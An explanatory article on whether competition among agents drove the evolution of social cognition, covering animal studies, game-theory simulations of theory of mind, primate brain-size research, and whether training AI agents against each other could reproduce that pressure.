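# Competition between agents as a source of social cognition, and whether training AI systems can reproduce it

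## What is the claim about competition and social cognition?

Social cognition is the set of mental abilities that animals and people use to perceive, predict, influence and cooperate with other agents. Humans have unusually strong social cognition, and biologists have long argued about why. According to one answer, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, managing rivals and allies in complex social groups was a main reason primates, including humans, evolved intelligence. Some AI researchers have since asked whether artificial agents that learn in competition with one another face a similar pressure.

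Ravens offer a small example of these abilities. A raven hides spare food, and other ravens that see where it went will steal it. When a rival is nearby, the owner hides its food faster, uses obstacles as screens, or waits until the rival has gone. The owner may understand that the rival can see, or it may only be reacting to the direction of the rival's head and eyes. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They used two rooms joined by windows, each with a cover that had a peephole in it. First they recorded how each bird hid food with the covers open and a rival watching, and again with the covers shut. Then they taught each bird to use a peephole. An experimenter on the far side called the bird to the hole, hid cheese while it watched, and let it come round to find the cheese. In the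 test, the covers were shut, one peephole was open, and the next room contained only a hidden loudspeaker playing raven calls.

The nine birds that completed the test finished hiding their food sooner, and went back to improve the hiding place less often, than they did when the covers and peepholes were all shut. They had no gaze to read. Bugnyar and colleagues concluded that the ravens had generalised from their own experience of looking through the hole. The evidence is suggestive but thin. It comes from nine hand-reared birds with two playback trials each. The difference in hiding time between the peephole and open-window conditions only just missed statistical significance (P = 0.08), so it is generous to say the birds behaved the same as when watched. As a group, they also did not move their food to the side of the room that the open hole did not cover. Related findings have weaker support.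 *The elusive perspective of a food thief* (Zeiträg and Jacobs, 2021) describes experiments in which Amodio and colleagues retested Eurasian jays that had seemed, in earlier studies at the same laboratory, to take account of what an onlooker could see and wanted to eat. This time the jays showed no clear preference for hiding food out of view or for hiding one kind of nut over another.

The stronger interpretation of the raven result is that the birds have a rudimentary theory of mind. Theory of mind means predicting or explaining an agent's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. Bugnyar and colleagues argued only that ravens attribute seeing, which is simpler than attributing belief. The standard test of belief attribution in humans is the false-belief task, which checks whether a subject expects somebody to act on a belief that the subject knows to be wrong. Psychologists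 call the number of nested attributions the order of theory of mind. "The thief believes the cheese is under the log" is first order. "The thief believes that I believe the cheese is safe" is second order, and a thief who pretends not to have noticed the cheese is exploiting such a belief.

An animal can be socially skilful without attributing beliefs or desires to others. *After 150 years of watching* recounts a dispute over scrub jays, which move their hidden food if another bird saw them hide it. The original experimenters took this as a sign that the jays adopt the other bird's perspective; Penn and Povinelli replied that the jays have learnt to move food when watched. If a jay following such a rule also forms and updates an estimate of how a particular rival will act, it is doing a simple form of what game theorists and AI researchers call opponent modelling. A computer program that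 anticipates its opponent's moves can likewise do so without attributing beliefs or desires to the opponent.

### How the idea arose

Until the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved to deal with physical problems, such as finding food, remembering safe places and noticing danger. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, recalls that the human version of this idea was called "Man the tool maker", and that its supporters treated complex societies as a by-product of technical skill. But in 1953, after watching male baboons manoeuvre around one another, Michael Chance and Allan Mead suggested that social challenges might select for intelligence in general. Alison Jolly, who studied ring-tailed lemurs in Madagascar, went further in a 1966 paper. Her lemurs were highly social but seemed inept with objects, so she proposed that perhaps primate social life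 came first and intelligence grew out of it.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave the fullest early statement of the claim in *The social function of intellect* (1976). Apes reason impressively in laboratory tests, but nobody seemed to have seen them use this ability to solve a practical problem in the wild. Humphrey had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and found that they did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do use techniques such as fishing for termites with a probe, but they can learn these by trial and error or by copying an experienced neighbour. Natural selection should not maintain an ability that uses a lot of resources if the animal never needs it, so Humphrey asked what the apes were using theirs for.

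Humphrey found his answer while watching caged monkeys at a laboratory in Madingley, near Cambridge. They had almost nothing to handle or explore, but they lived in groups of eight or nine and could manipulate each other. One day he noticed an infant pestering its mother, two adolescents in a mock fight, and a female trying to edge up to a male who was grooming another monkey. He argued that other animals are a harder problem than termites because they react. The evidence about them is "ephemeral, ambiguous and liable to change", partly because of one's own actions, so planning involves a branching tree of moves and replies, as in chess.

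Humphrey then added competition to the theory. In a society of this kind, an animal's intellectual adversaries belong to its own breeding community, so any heritable trait that helps an individual outwit its fellows will spread through that community and make the next generation harder to outwit. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet". Biologists more often call it an arms race, in which each side's improvement raises the pressure on the other to improve. Cheetahs and gazelles are the textbook example, but in Humphrey's version both sides belong to the same gene pool. He expected the process to stop eventually, because socialising takes time from feeding. An animal that spends all morning socialising, he reckoned, must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon.

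In a postscript, Humphrey credited Jolly with anticipating several of his points and sketched a way to test the theory. In the test, the subject could get what it wanted only by adapting to a partner whose behaviour kept changing, partly in response to the subject's own. The partner could be a computer-controlled "social robot".

The hypothesis was named after Machiavelli only later. In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), the primatologist Frans de Waal used quotations from Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees choose and drop their allies. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten then collected the papers by Chance and Mead, Jolly and Humphrey, along with newer studies, in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988). That title has misled people. In *Celebrating the Continued Importance of "Machiavellian Intelligence" Thirty Years On*, Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018) call it a common misconception that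 the hypothesis concerns only competitive or aggressive behaviour. It covers grooming, friendship and reconciliation after fights as much as deceit. The competition in the hypothesis is for reproductive success, and an animal may compete best by being a reliable friend. These social skills need not involve theory of mind, even when they include deceit. Byrne describes a young monkey that screams when an adult is monopolising good food, which brings its high-ranking mother rushing in to drive the adult off. He thinks that good memory and fast learning from lucky coincidences can explain most recorded cases of monkey deception.

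The idea was also ambiguous from the start. According to Hopper and colleagues, Whiten and Byrne found three hypotheses in Humphrey's essay. The first is that animals in complex societies have evolved some cognitive adaptations to social life, which hardly anyone would dispute. The second is that social complexity selects for greater general intelligence, and the third is that it selects for better social cognition in particular. Researchers have mostly pursued the hypothesis about general intelligence, usually by comparing brain size with group size across species, and the results conflict. Thirty years after the book, Byrne himself wrote that the hope of a complete explanation along these lines was "no longer tenable", though he still considered living among long-term associates one serious pressure among several.

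### The argument as four claims

Humphrey's robot was to be the tester and the animal the subject. The proposal that AI researchers now discuss makes the machine the learner. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, a paper written largely at Google DeepMind, argue that natural intelligence emerged among interacting agents and that artificial intelligence might advance by the same route. In their account of the cognitive arms race, better social cognition lets an individual predict and control others while making that individual harder to predict, which raises the standard for everyone else. To get from monkeys in a cage to the character of a future AI system, however, one needs four separate claims:

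1. Humans invest heavily in modelling other agents.
2. Selection among competing agents caused that investment.
3. Training AI agents against one another can recreate the relevant pressure.
4. The same pressure shapes the goals of the systems that the training produces.

"Invest" is close to literal here, because brain tissue consumes energy constantly. Byrne points out that an unusually large brain is therefore a burden and a risk, which some benefit must have outweighed.

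Any of the four claims could be false while the others are true. If people get through most of social life on habit and convention and seldom model anyone in depth, claim 1 would be an exaggeration, but competition might still explain the modelling they do, and might still produce modelling in machines. If the demands of finding fruit enlarged the primate brain and social skill was a by-product, claim 2 would be false, but engineers could still get opponent modelling by making programs compete with each other.

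Claim 3 may be false even if Humphrey was right about the monkeys, because a training environment can leave out whatever kept the arms race going among our ancestors. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see such a limit in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. As the players improve, the strategies worth using shrink to a small set that beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so the players meet little that is new. As for claim 4, competition might improve only a system's predictions about others, while its goals come from the engineers' choice of training signal or the text it learned from. Evidence for one claim may therefore not support another. For example, a program that bluffs well at poker lends some support to claim 3 but is no evidence about why human brains are large.

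### How selection and training change a system

Natural selection changes populations rather than individual animals. Some differences between individuals are inherited, and individuals with certain variants leave more offspring, so those variants become more common over generations. Each animal inherits a body, a way of learning, and a set of innate drives. These drives are motivations, such as hunger or fear, that the genome builds in and that shape what the animal learns to want.

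Reinforcement learning changes a single system during training. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal settings to make actions that led to high reward more likely. This can reinforce a good action that the program rarely tries, but not one it never tries. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that in a small, unchanging world, agents trained this way settle into repeating the same actions in the same situations and stop learning.

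In self-play, an agent trains by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. It wins some of these games, whereas a beginner playing a grandmaster would lose every time and so never receive a reward to learn from. As the agent improves, so do its opponents, and researchers call the resulting series of increasingly hard tasks an autocurriculum. This resembles Humphrey's ratchet, except that a program can learn from losing to its own copy, while a monkey outwitted by its rivals leaves fewer descendants.

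Pretraining, the long first phase of training a language model, involves no opponent. The model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts it according to how far off each prediction was. This gives the model its general abilities. A shorter phase, fine-tuning, then adapts it to particular uses with selected examples or reinforcement learning, and can include self-play. People wrote most of the pretraining text, and they write constantly about what other people think and want, so a language model may acquire social reasoning from that text. A model's success on a false-belief test therefore does not show that competition between machines produces theory of mind. The model may have learnt from the writing of people, whose own social reasoning may have evolved through competition among their ancestors.

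### Reward, goals and concern for others

Claim 4 is about goals, which are different from rewards. A reward is the signal that the training algorithm uses to change the agent. A goal is an outcome that a system keeps steering towards, even in situations unlike those of its training. Suppose that engineers reward a program for catching an opponent in a maze, and that in every training maze the opponent happens to stand beside a red door. The program may learn to pursue opponents or to head for red doors, because both habits earn the same reward. The engineers will not find out which it learned until they test it in a maze where the opponent is somewhere else.

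Evolution shows the same gap between the benefit of a behaviour and the motive for it. Ravens that protect their food probably raise more young, but there is no reason to think that a raven guarding cheese is thinking of its descendants. Byrne makes the same point about social behaviour in general: "The ultimate benefits are selfish; the proximate means may be altruistic, or not." Old World monkeys groom unrelated companions, who later come to their aid in fights. Selection favoured the grooming because of this aid, but the monkey may simply be fond of its companion. The fact that a pressure is competitive is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to the motives it produces.

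Modelling another agent is also different from caring about it. Hopper and colleagues describe a drinking fountain that Schweinfurth and colleagues gave to chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. Its buttons were three metres from the spout, so no animal could press and drink at once. A 24-year-old male named Bobby coerced two youngsters, aged four and six, into pressing while he drank the juice. He used whatever he understood about them for his own benefit. An animal can also feed and guard its young without representing any of their beliefs.

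Humphrey noticed the distinction in 1976, when he described where his comparison with chess stopped working. A good chess player plays only to win, but social animals' selfishness is tempered by what he called sympathy, a tendency to identify with one's partner and so make the partner's goals to some extent one's own. He thought sympathy was probably a biological adaptation in its own right, and admitted that nobody had yet thought through its role in detail.

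## How can competition between agents make mind-reading pay?

Humphrey compared social life to chess, but a much simpler game is enough to show when understanding a rival is worth the effort. A hider puts food in one of two places, left or right, and a seeker looks in one of them. The game is zero-sum. If the seeker finds the food, he gains 1 and the hider loses 1, and if he misses it, the payoffs are reversed. In experiments reported in *Reading wild minds*, primates of seven species played this game by guessing which of two hands held a piece of fruit. One of their opponents put the fruit in the same hand 65% of the time.

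### A hider with a habit

Suppose the hider chooses left 70% of the time. A seeker who has noticed this should look left every time. He finds the food in 70% of rounds and misses it in 30%, so on average he earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 a round. If he looked left only 70% of the time, to match her habit, he would earn 0.16. A seeker who guesses at random earns an average of zero against any hider.

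If every hider favoured left, the seeker would not need to model anyone, because an inborn habit of looking left would earn the same 0.4. But if half of the predictable hiders favour left and half favour right, he has to learn which side each one favours. If he has watched a hider hide food once and bets on the same place, he can expect only 0.16 in the next round. After three rounds, betting on the side she has used most earns him about 0.23. He gets close to 0.4 only with hiders he meets many times, which may be one reason why long-term companions matter in accounts of social intelligence.

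Now suppose that the brain tissue and attention needed for modelling reduce the seeker's payoff by 0.1 a round, and ignore the time he needs to learn. He then earns 0.3 against a predictable hider but loses 0.1 against one who chooses at random, because she has no habit to discover. If a fraction *q* of hiders are predictable and the rest are random, a modelling seeker earns 0.4*q* − 0.1 on average. This is more than a guesser earns only if *q* is above one quarter. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of a trait depends on how common it and competing traits are in the population.

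### From habits to an arms race

Predictable hiders lose 0.4 a round to every seeker who models them, so a hider who can predict those seekers has an advantage. Using second-order theory of mind, she might reason, "He thinks I mean to hide it on the left, so I will put it on the right." Suppose she correctly predicts where a modelling seeker will look 70% of the time, and that her thinking also costs 0.1 a round. The seekers' average earnings before any costs are as follows, and the hiders' are the same with the sign reversed.

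| | Predictable hider | Random hider | Second-order hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing seeker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modelling seeker | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

In a population where all hiders are predictable and all seekers guess, a mutant seeker who models the hiders earns 0.3 a round while the other seekers earn nothing, so modelling spreads. Once more than one seeker in eight is a modeller, second-order hiders do better than predictable ones and spread too. When second-order hiders make up more than three-eighths of the hiders, modelling seekers earn less than guessers and their numbers fall. Second-order hiders then do worse than predictable ones, so predictable hiders recover, modelling seekers again earn more than guessers, and the cycle repeats.

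Humphrey's ratchet works only if seekers respond by thinking further ahead instead of going back to guesswork. Such a seeker expects the hider to avoid her usual place, so he looks in the other one. A hider who predicts this gains the next advantage, and the arms race continues. Whether selection keeps favoring higher orders of mind-reading or cycles through the same strategies depends on whether mutants capable of the next order appear and on how demanding each extra order is.

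### Why a perfect opponent is not worth modelling

Hiders can also defend themselves by choosing each place at random half the time. A random hider breaks even against every seeker in the table and loses no points for thinking. She does better than a predictable hider as soon as any seekers are modellers, and better than a second-order hider unless more than a quarter of seekers are modellers. As random hiding spreads, modelling seekers have fewer patterns to exploit, but they still lose 0.1 points a round for thinking.

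If the seekers also choose at random, the game is at equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The same reasoning applies to every two-player zero-sum game. Against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, a player cannot average more than a fixed payoff, and can secure that payoff by playing an equilibrium strategy too, without knowing anything about the opponent. Modelling such an opponent therefore takes effort without raising the player's average payoff.

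A zero-sum contest thus rewards modelling only while opponents remain imperfect. Predictable hiders could return, since their habit does them no harm when no seeker is looking for it. If they drifted above a quarter of the population, seekers would benefit from modelling again. Otherwise the pressure to model is gone, and the contest has selected for unpredictability. This matters for claim 3 as well as for animals, because two programs at equilibrium in such a game gain nothing by modelling each other.

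Most social life is not zero-sum. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and the game may have several equilibria. If two friends want to meet but prefer different cafés, meeting at either café is an equilibrium. Even if both friends are perfectly rational, each needs to know where the other is going.

### How many orders are useful

In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) compared these two kinds of game. They simulated five types of player, called 0-ToM to 4-ToM. A 0-ToM player tracks only how often its opponent makes each choice. A 1-ToM player assumes it faces a 0-ToM player and works out what that player expects and wants. A 2-ToM player allows for either a 0-ToM or a 1-ToM opponent and has to learn from the opponent's moves which one it faces. The pattern continues up to 4-ToM. A seeker who only counted how often each hiding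 place was used would be 0-ToM, and the hider who outwitted him would be 1-ToM.

Devaine and colleagues had every type play every type, including its own, for 512 rounds, and repeated each pairing 500 times. The games were the two-place hiding game and "battle of the sexes", which has the same structure as the problem of the two cafés. In the hiding game, the player with the higher order always won on average. The 0-ToM players wrongly predicted nearly every move by a 1-ToM player. But the winner's margin shrank as the gap in orders grew. Devaine and colleagues call this an "informational cost", because a player who allows for many kinds of opponent makes less accurate predictions from the same moves.

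The coordination game gave different results. Two 0-ToM players failed to coordinate, as did two 1-ToM players, but players of unequal order did well together, and the less sophisticated partner was no worse off. Two 2-ToM players also succeeded, because one mistakenly came to believe that its partner was 0-ToM and the other that its partner was 1-ToM, so they behaved like an unequal pair. Orders above the second brought no further benefit.

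Devaine and colleagues then simulated evolution by letting each type's share of the population grow when it earned more than the average. When all the games were hiding games, the types died out in order, starting with 0-ToM, until only 4-ToM was left. 4-ToM was the highest order in the simulation, so competition alone set no upper limit in this model, despite the informational cost. When all the games were coordination games, the population settled into a mixture of 1-ToM and 2-ToM. These two types also made up most of the population in mixed environments once coordination games were common enough, and longer games lowered the share of coordination games needed.

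The model leaves out the biological demands of thinking. Devaine and colleagues count this as a strength, because it shows that those demands are not needed to explain why people reason to only a few orders. But the omission also makes the competitive result fragile. When they added players who always follow the equilibrium strategy, which in the hiding game is to choose at random, these players never took over. In this model, though, a 4-ToM player loses nothing by trying to read a random opponent, and it gains from any weaker players that remain. By the arithmetic of the hiding game, deducting 0.1 a round from the 4-ToM players' scores would give random players the advantage once the weaker players had gone, because the 4-ToM players would then lose an average of 0.1 a round while random players broke even.

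Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, found a similar limit with much simpler players, who never learn anything about their opponents. They used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns to either take 80% of a pot of money and end the game, or leave the pot to double. The pot starts at 0.5, so the first player can take 0.4 at once and leave 0.1 for the other. In the four-step version, the pot reaches 8 if nobody takes it, and the first player gets 6.4 and the second 1.6.

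Perfectly rational players would never get that far. At the fourth step, the second player gets 3.2 by taking the pot and only 1.6 by leaving it. The first player can foresee this and should take the pot at the third step. By the same reasoning, the second player should take it at the second step, and the first player should take it immediately. But in experiments, most games end between a third and two-thirds of the way through.

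Each simulated player had a fixed belief about when people take the pot and a fixed depth of reasoning, from zero to four. Suppose Alice believes people take the pot at step 3, and she reasons to depth two. She imagines that Bob expects her to take it at step 3 and therefore plans to take it at step 2, so she should take it at step 1. Lenaerts and colleagues also let players err by one step in either direction at each level of reasoning. Higher-earning strategies spread through a population of 500.

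Reasoning two levels deep became the most common and four levels deep the rarest, although deeper reasoning carried no penalty. The players also evolved to be too optimistic. Under strong selection, one successful strategy was to start from the belief that nobody ever takes the pot and reason down three levels from there, which led players to take it about halfway through. This strategy depended on players making mistakes in their reasoning. If they made an error at no more than 6% of the levels, taking the pot immediately was the only stable outcome, but above 12% selection favoured the optimistic players.

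This result comes from a mixture of shared and opposed interests. Both players benefit if the pot grows, but they compete over who takes it. When Lenaerts and colleagues kept the pot at a constant size, players who took it early and did not reason about each other became the most common. A penalty for each level of reasoning changed the pattern of beliefs only when it was excessive.

The preference for depth two is less secure. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the error rate (about 19%) and the strength of selection to match how people behaved in earlier experiments, so the model resembles human play partly because it was fitted to it. They also tried two other rules for how players reason from one level to the next, and with those rules, the settings that best matched the human data favoured depths of zero and one.

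### When the situation keeps changing

A player who has the right habit by luck, like the seeker born with a habit of looking left, does as well as one who works out the right move, and avoids the burden of thinking. Lenaerts and colleagues describe a 1993 evolutionary model by Stahl in which smarter players gained no lasting advantage for this reason. If the game never changes, the right move can evolve as a habit, without players having to work it out.

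Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, reply that the game does keep changing. Suppose one player chooses left or right and then a second player does the same, so that the game can end in four ways. If each ending can have any of 100 outcomes, there are 100⁴ = 100 million different games. A player who learns each game separately will almost never see the same one twice. But there are only 4,950 pairs of outcomes, and once the first player has seen which outcome the second prefers in each pair, she can predict his move in all 100 million games.

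Robalino and Robson formalized this as a theorem in a 2014 working paper. In their model, new outcomes keep arriving, and the number of games played between arrivals grows as the number of outcomes raised to a power α. The total number of games played therefore grows roughly as the number of outcomes raised to the power α + 1. In the two-move game, the number of pairs to learn grows as the square of the number of outcomes, and the number of possible games grows as the fourth power. If α is between 1 and 3, players have time to learn the pairs but not the games. Robalino and Robson proved that, in that case, players who learn the others' preferences and respond optimally take over every role in which a player has to anticipate a later move. This holds even if the naive players are fully rational the second time they meet a situation.

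The theorem also holds if learning preferences carries a small penalty. Outside this range of α, a penalty could give the naive players the advantage, because novelty arrives either too fast for anyone to keep up or so slowly that simple experience is enough.

The second players in this model are worth modelling even though they choose perfectly. This is consistent with the result for zero-sum games, because in the hiding game each player already knows that the other wants the opposite of what she wants. In Robalino and Robson's games, the players' interests may agree or conflict, and nobody knows in advance which. Social cognition can therefore be useful when preferences are varied and unfamiliar, even if opponents make no mistakes. However, the players learn only about preferences, not beliefs. Robalino and Robson add that their players could be "zombies" in the philosophers' sense, with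 no inner life, so the theorem also covers purely mechanical opponent modelling.

### Finding partners worth helping

Theory of mind does not by itself make a player cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Devaine and colleagues note that their players defect in this game regardless of their order of theory of mind.

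When cooperation is in both players' interest, understanding each other's goals can be enough to produce it. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) simulated two hunters who could each catch a rabbit alone or catch a stag together. Hunters who ignored each other's goals ended up with the rabbit, while those who used higher-order reasoning about each other went for the stag. But changing what unsophisticated hunters valued, by making their payoffs prosocial, produced exactly the same behaviour. Evolution could therefore produce cooperation by changing what an animal wants, without improving its understanding of others.

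Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, combined the two. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values its own payoff plus a share of every other player's payoff. The share is its current estimate of the probability that the other player is a reciprocator too:

*U*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ + Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ᵢ is the agent's own payoff, *R*ⱼ is the payoff of another player *j*, and *B*ᵢⱼ is the agent's belief that *j* values others the way the agent does. Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner 3. Giving is worth 3*B*ᵢⱼ − 1 to the agent, so it gives if *B*ᵢⱼ is above one third. Its belief starts at 0.5, so it gives to strangers. If the partner keeps everything, the belief falls and the agent stops giving.

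The agent needs second-order theory of mind to interpret a refusal. If Alice refuses to help Bob, she may be selfish, or she may be a reciprocator who thinks that Bob is selfish. To tell these apart, Bob must consider what Alice believes about him. If he has just refused to help her, he should not conclude much from her refusal. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that each pair of players draws the same conclusions from whatever both have seen.

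Reciprocators competed in populations of ten with selfish players, who cared only about their own payoff, and players who valued everyone's payoff equally. No two games were the same. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5 on average, and players took a random action by mistake 2.5% of the time. Selfish players won if each pair met fewer than three times, but reciprocators became the most common type if each pair met three or more times. With nine meetings, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players until the rate of mistakes reached about 30%. Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair met twice, if enough players watched one another's behaviour, but selfish players won once observers misperceived about 7.5% of actions.

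Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also entered the reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against well-known simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The simple cooperative strategies broke down when mistakes exceeded 10%, whereas the reciprocator survived two to three times that rate. It weighs its whole history with a partner, so it can treat a single bad move by an old partner as an accident.

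In this model, theory of mind benefits agents through cooperation. The types compete for places in the next generation, but reciprocators win because they help one another and stop helping selfish players. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the benefits of cooperation may have driven the evolution of theory of mind. However, the model gives reciprocators a willingness to value others from the start, and their theory of mind only directs this generosity towards suitable partners. The selfish type also does whatever benefits it in the current game, so the main contest includes no selfish player who models the reciprocators and cooperates only as long as it benefits from doing so.

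The simulations also leave out any loss of earnings from the effort of inference, and such a loss could matter. Where nearly everyone is a reciprocator, a player who helps everybody earns about as much as the rest without having to model anyone. If modelling reduced earnings, players who help everybody would spread until there were enough of them for selfish players to exploit. As in the hiding game, modelling would be worthwhile only while there were enough of the players it guards against.

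### When brains are expensive

Thinking carries little or no penalty in all of these models, but it carries a larger one in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), by Gavrilets and Vose. Their simulated males compete for mates using learned social strategies. One set of genes controls how easily a male learns strategies from others, and another controls how many he can hold. Both abilities reduce his chance of surviving to adulthood. With the penalties that Gavrilets and Vose chose, a male with the maximum of both has a 78% chance of surviving, against 100% for a male with neither.

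A male's chance of winning a contest depends on how much better his strategies are than his rival's, and a strategy both males know gives neither an advantage. Competition therefore keeps rewarding males who know strategies that the others do not. In the standard version of the model, a male who won every contest fathered young at ten times the rate of an average male.

The populations contained 50 to 150 individuals, and both abilities started at zero. For thousands of generations almost nothing happened, because a male needed both room for strategies and the ability to learn them to benefit from either. Eventually some males had a little of both, and the two abilities rose rapidly together. Gavrilets and Vose call this phase a "cognitive explosion". They estimate that considerable cognitive abilities can evolve this way in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or roughly 200,000 to 500,000 years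 for humans.

Larger brains made death before adulthood more likely, which helped to end the explosion. Learning ability settled at an intermediate level, where more of these deaths would have cancelled any further gain in mating. But capacity rose to around the maximum that the program allowed, so the deaths did less to limit it. Weaker competition also lowered capacity in one set of runs. When Gavrilets and Vose reduced the number of mates available to the most successful males from 20 to 5, average capacity fell from 57 strategies to 47.5, out of a possible 64.

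Of all these models, this one comes closest to the arms race that Humphrey described, and competition for mates is the only thing driving it. But it contains no theory of mind, because the males never represent a rival's beliefs, or even his habits. They win by knowing more tricks than he does. The tricks became simpler during the explosion because males learned the easy ones faster.

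## Does evidence from humans and other animals support the claim?

The simulation by Gavrilets and Vose shows that competition could enlarge a brain. Biologists have investigated whether it enlarged the human brain by comparing living primates, modelling the growth of the human body, and testing apes and young children. Their evidence bears on whether the pressure came from other animals or from the difficulty of getting food and, if it came from other animals, whether rivals mattered more than partners and teachers.

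### Brain size and group size

Nobody can measure how demanding social life was for an extinct ape, so researchers study living species, usually with group size as a rough measure of social difficulty. A group of five contains ten pairs of animals and a group of fifty contains 1,225, so an animal that keeps track of who gets on with whom has far more to remember in the larger group.

Dunbar (1992), in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, compared the neocortex ratios of 38 genera. This ratio is the volume of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Genera with a higher ratio lived in larger groups, while the ecological variables he tested showed no such relationship. Dunbar suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and so how many relationships it can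 follow at once. A year later he extended the trend to humans and predicted groups of about 148 people, now known as Dunbar's number, with a 95% confidence interval from 100 to 231. He admitted that this meant extrapolating well beyond the data.

According to *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* (2021), several later studies replicated the correlation, some only for females, but others found no significant relationship. Most of these studies reused the same brain measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, a reply to this kind of criticism, starts from the broader point that primates live in more complex societies and have larger brains than other animals.

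Some of the newer support comes from comparing individuals instead of species. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (2025) cites studies in which people and monkeys with larger social networks had larger brain areas for managing relationships. These studies avoid the reused species data, but a correlation cannot show whether the larger brain areas came before the larger networks. The article also notes that in mammals and birds generally, the contrast in brain size is between species that form pair bonds and species that live in herds. This suggests that group size is a poor measure of social difficulty. A wildebeest may know very few of the hundreds of animals around it, while a bird with a lifelong partner has to coordinate with that partner every day.

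Another limitation is that group size includes both rivals and allies, so even a perfect correlation with brain size would not show that competition enlarged the brain.

### Diet as a rival explanation

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) challenged the social account in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien recalls that Dunbar's graphs had convinced her as a student. One showed group size rising with the neocortex ratio, and another showed no relationship between that ratio and the amount of fruit in the diet. The 2017 study used whole-brain size, corrected for body size, in 144 species. That was more than three times the sample of earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). The researchers sorted the species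 into leaf-eaters, fruit-eaters, eaters of both, and omnivores that also ate animal protein. They measured sociality by group size, social system and mating system.

They also had to correct for ancestry. Ten closely related leaf-eating species may have inherited small brains from one ancestor, which would make them closer to one observation than to ten. After these corrections, diet predicted brain size, but the measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

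This has two possible explanations. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so a fruit-eater may need a good memory for places. Alternatively, leaves yield little energy and take a large gut to digest, so a leaf-eater may have less energy to spare for its brain. If the second explanation is right, diet limits brain size but does not determine what the brain is for, and a fruit-eater could still use most of its brain to deal with its companions.

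Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, reexamined the question using 128 species and a different model of evolution. The usual correction for ancestry assumes that brains adapt instantly to a new diet or society. They instead estimated how fast brains adapt and accounted for how long each lineage has had its current diet and social system. For example, a monkey whose ancestors began eating leaves only recently may still have a brain close in size to a fruit-eater's. Body mass alone explained about 80% of the variation in brain size. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the remaining variation.

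Both diet and social life mattered in this analysis. One of the largest increases in brain size came when primates moved from a system in which one male's range overlaps those of several females to one in which both sexes have several mates. Over the 73 million years of the primate family tree, that change would leave a lineage with a brain about three times as large relative to its body. Switching to a diet of leaves would shrink the brain by between a third and a half over the same period, although the standard errors are about as large as the estimated effects. Group size, the measure Dunbar had used, had a slight effect in the opposite direction from the one he found, with a doubling making the brain 2.7% smaller. Lemurs and their relatives probably account for that result.

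Grabowski and colleagues think brains shrank in leaf-eaters rather than growing in fruit-eaters, which fits the energy explanation. They do not rule out that the need to find fruit favoured large brains in the first place.

Other reanalyses also fall between the two positions. In *Why big brains?* (2021), diet appeared in every best-fitting model of primate brains, but two measures of sociality also had some support. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) compared 11 variables. The distance a species travels each day, a proxy for the difficulty of foraging, was associated with larger overall brain size. Population density, a proxy for social difficulty, had a weaker effect on the whole brain. Its effect on the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, was about as strong as that of distance, but it had no significant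 effect on a nearby region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Social life may therefore have enlarged particular regions without much effect on overall brain size.

The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) compared 44 published analyses and found that sociality was consistently linked to absolute brain size and to the neocortex, while diet was consistently linked to brain size relative to the body. Dunbar had studied the neocortex, and DeCasien and colleagues had studied relative brain size. Neither is a direct measure of intelligence, let alone of social cognition. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (2022) points out that theories of brain evolution assume that a relatively larger brain makes an animal more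 capable.

### What a comparison between species can show

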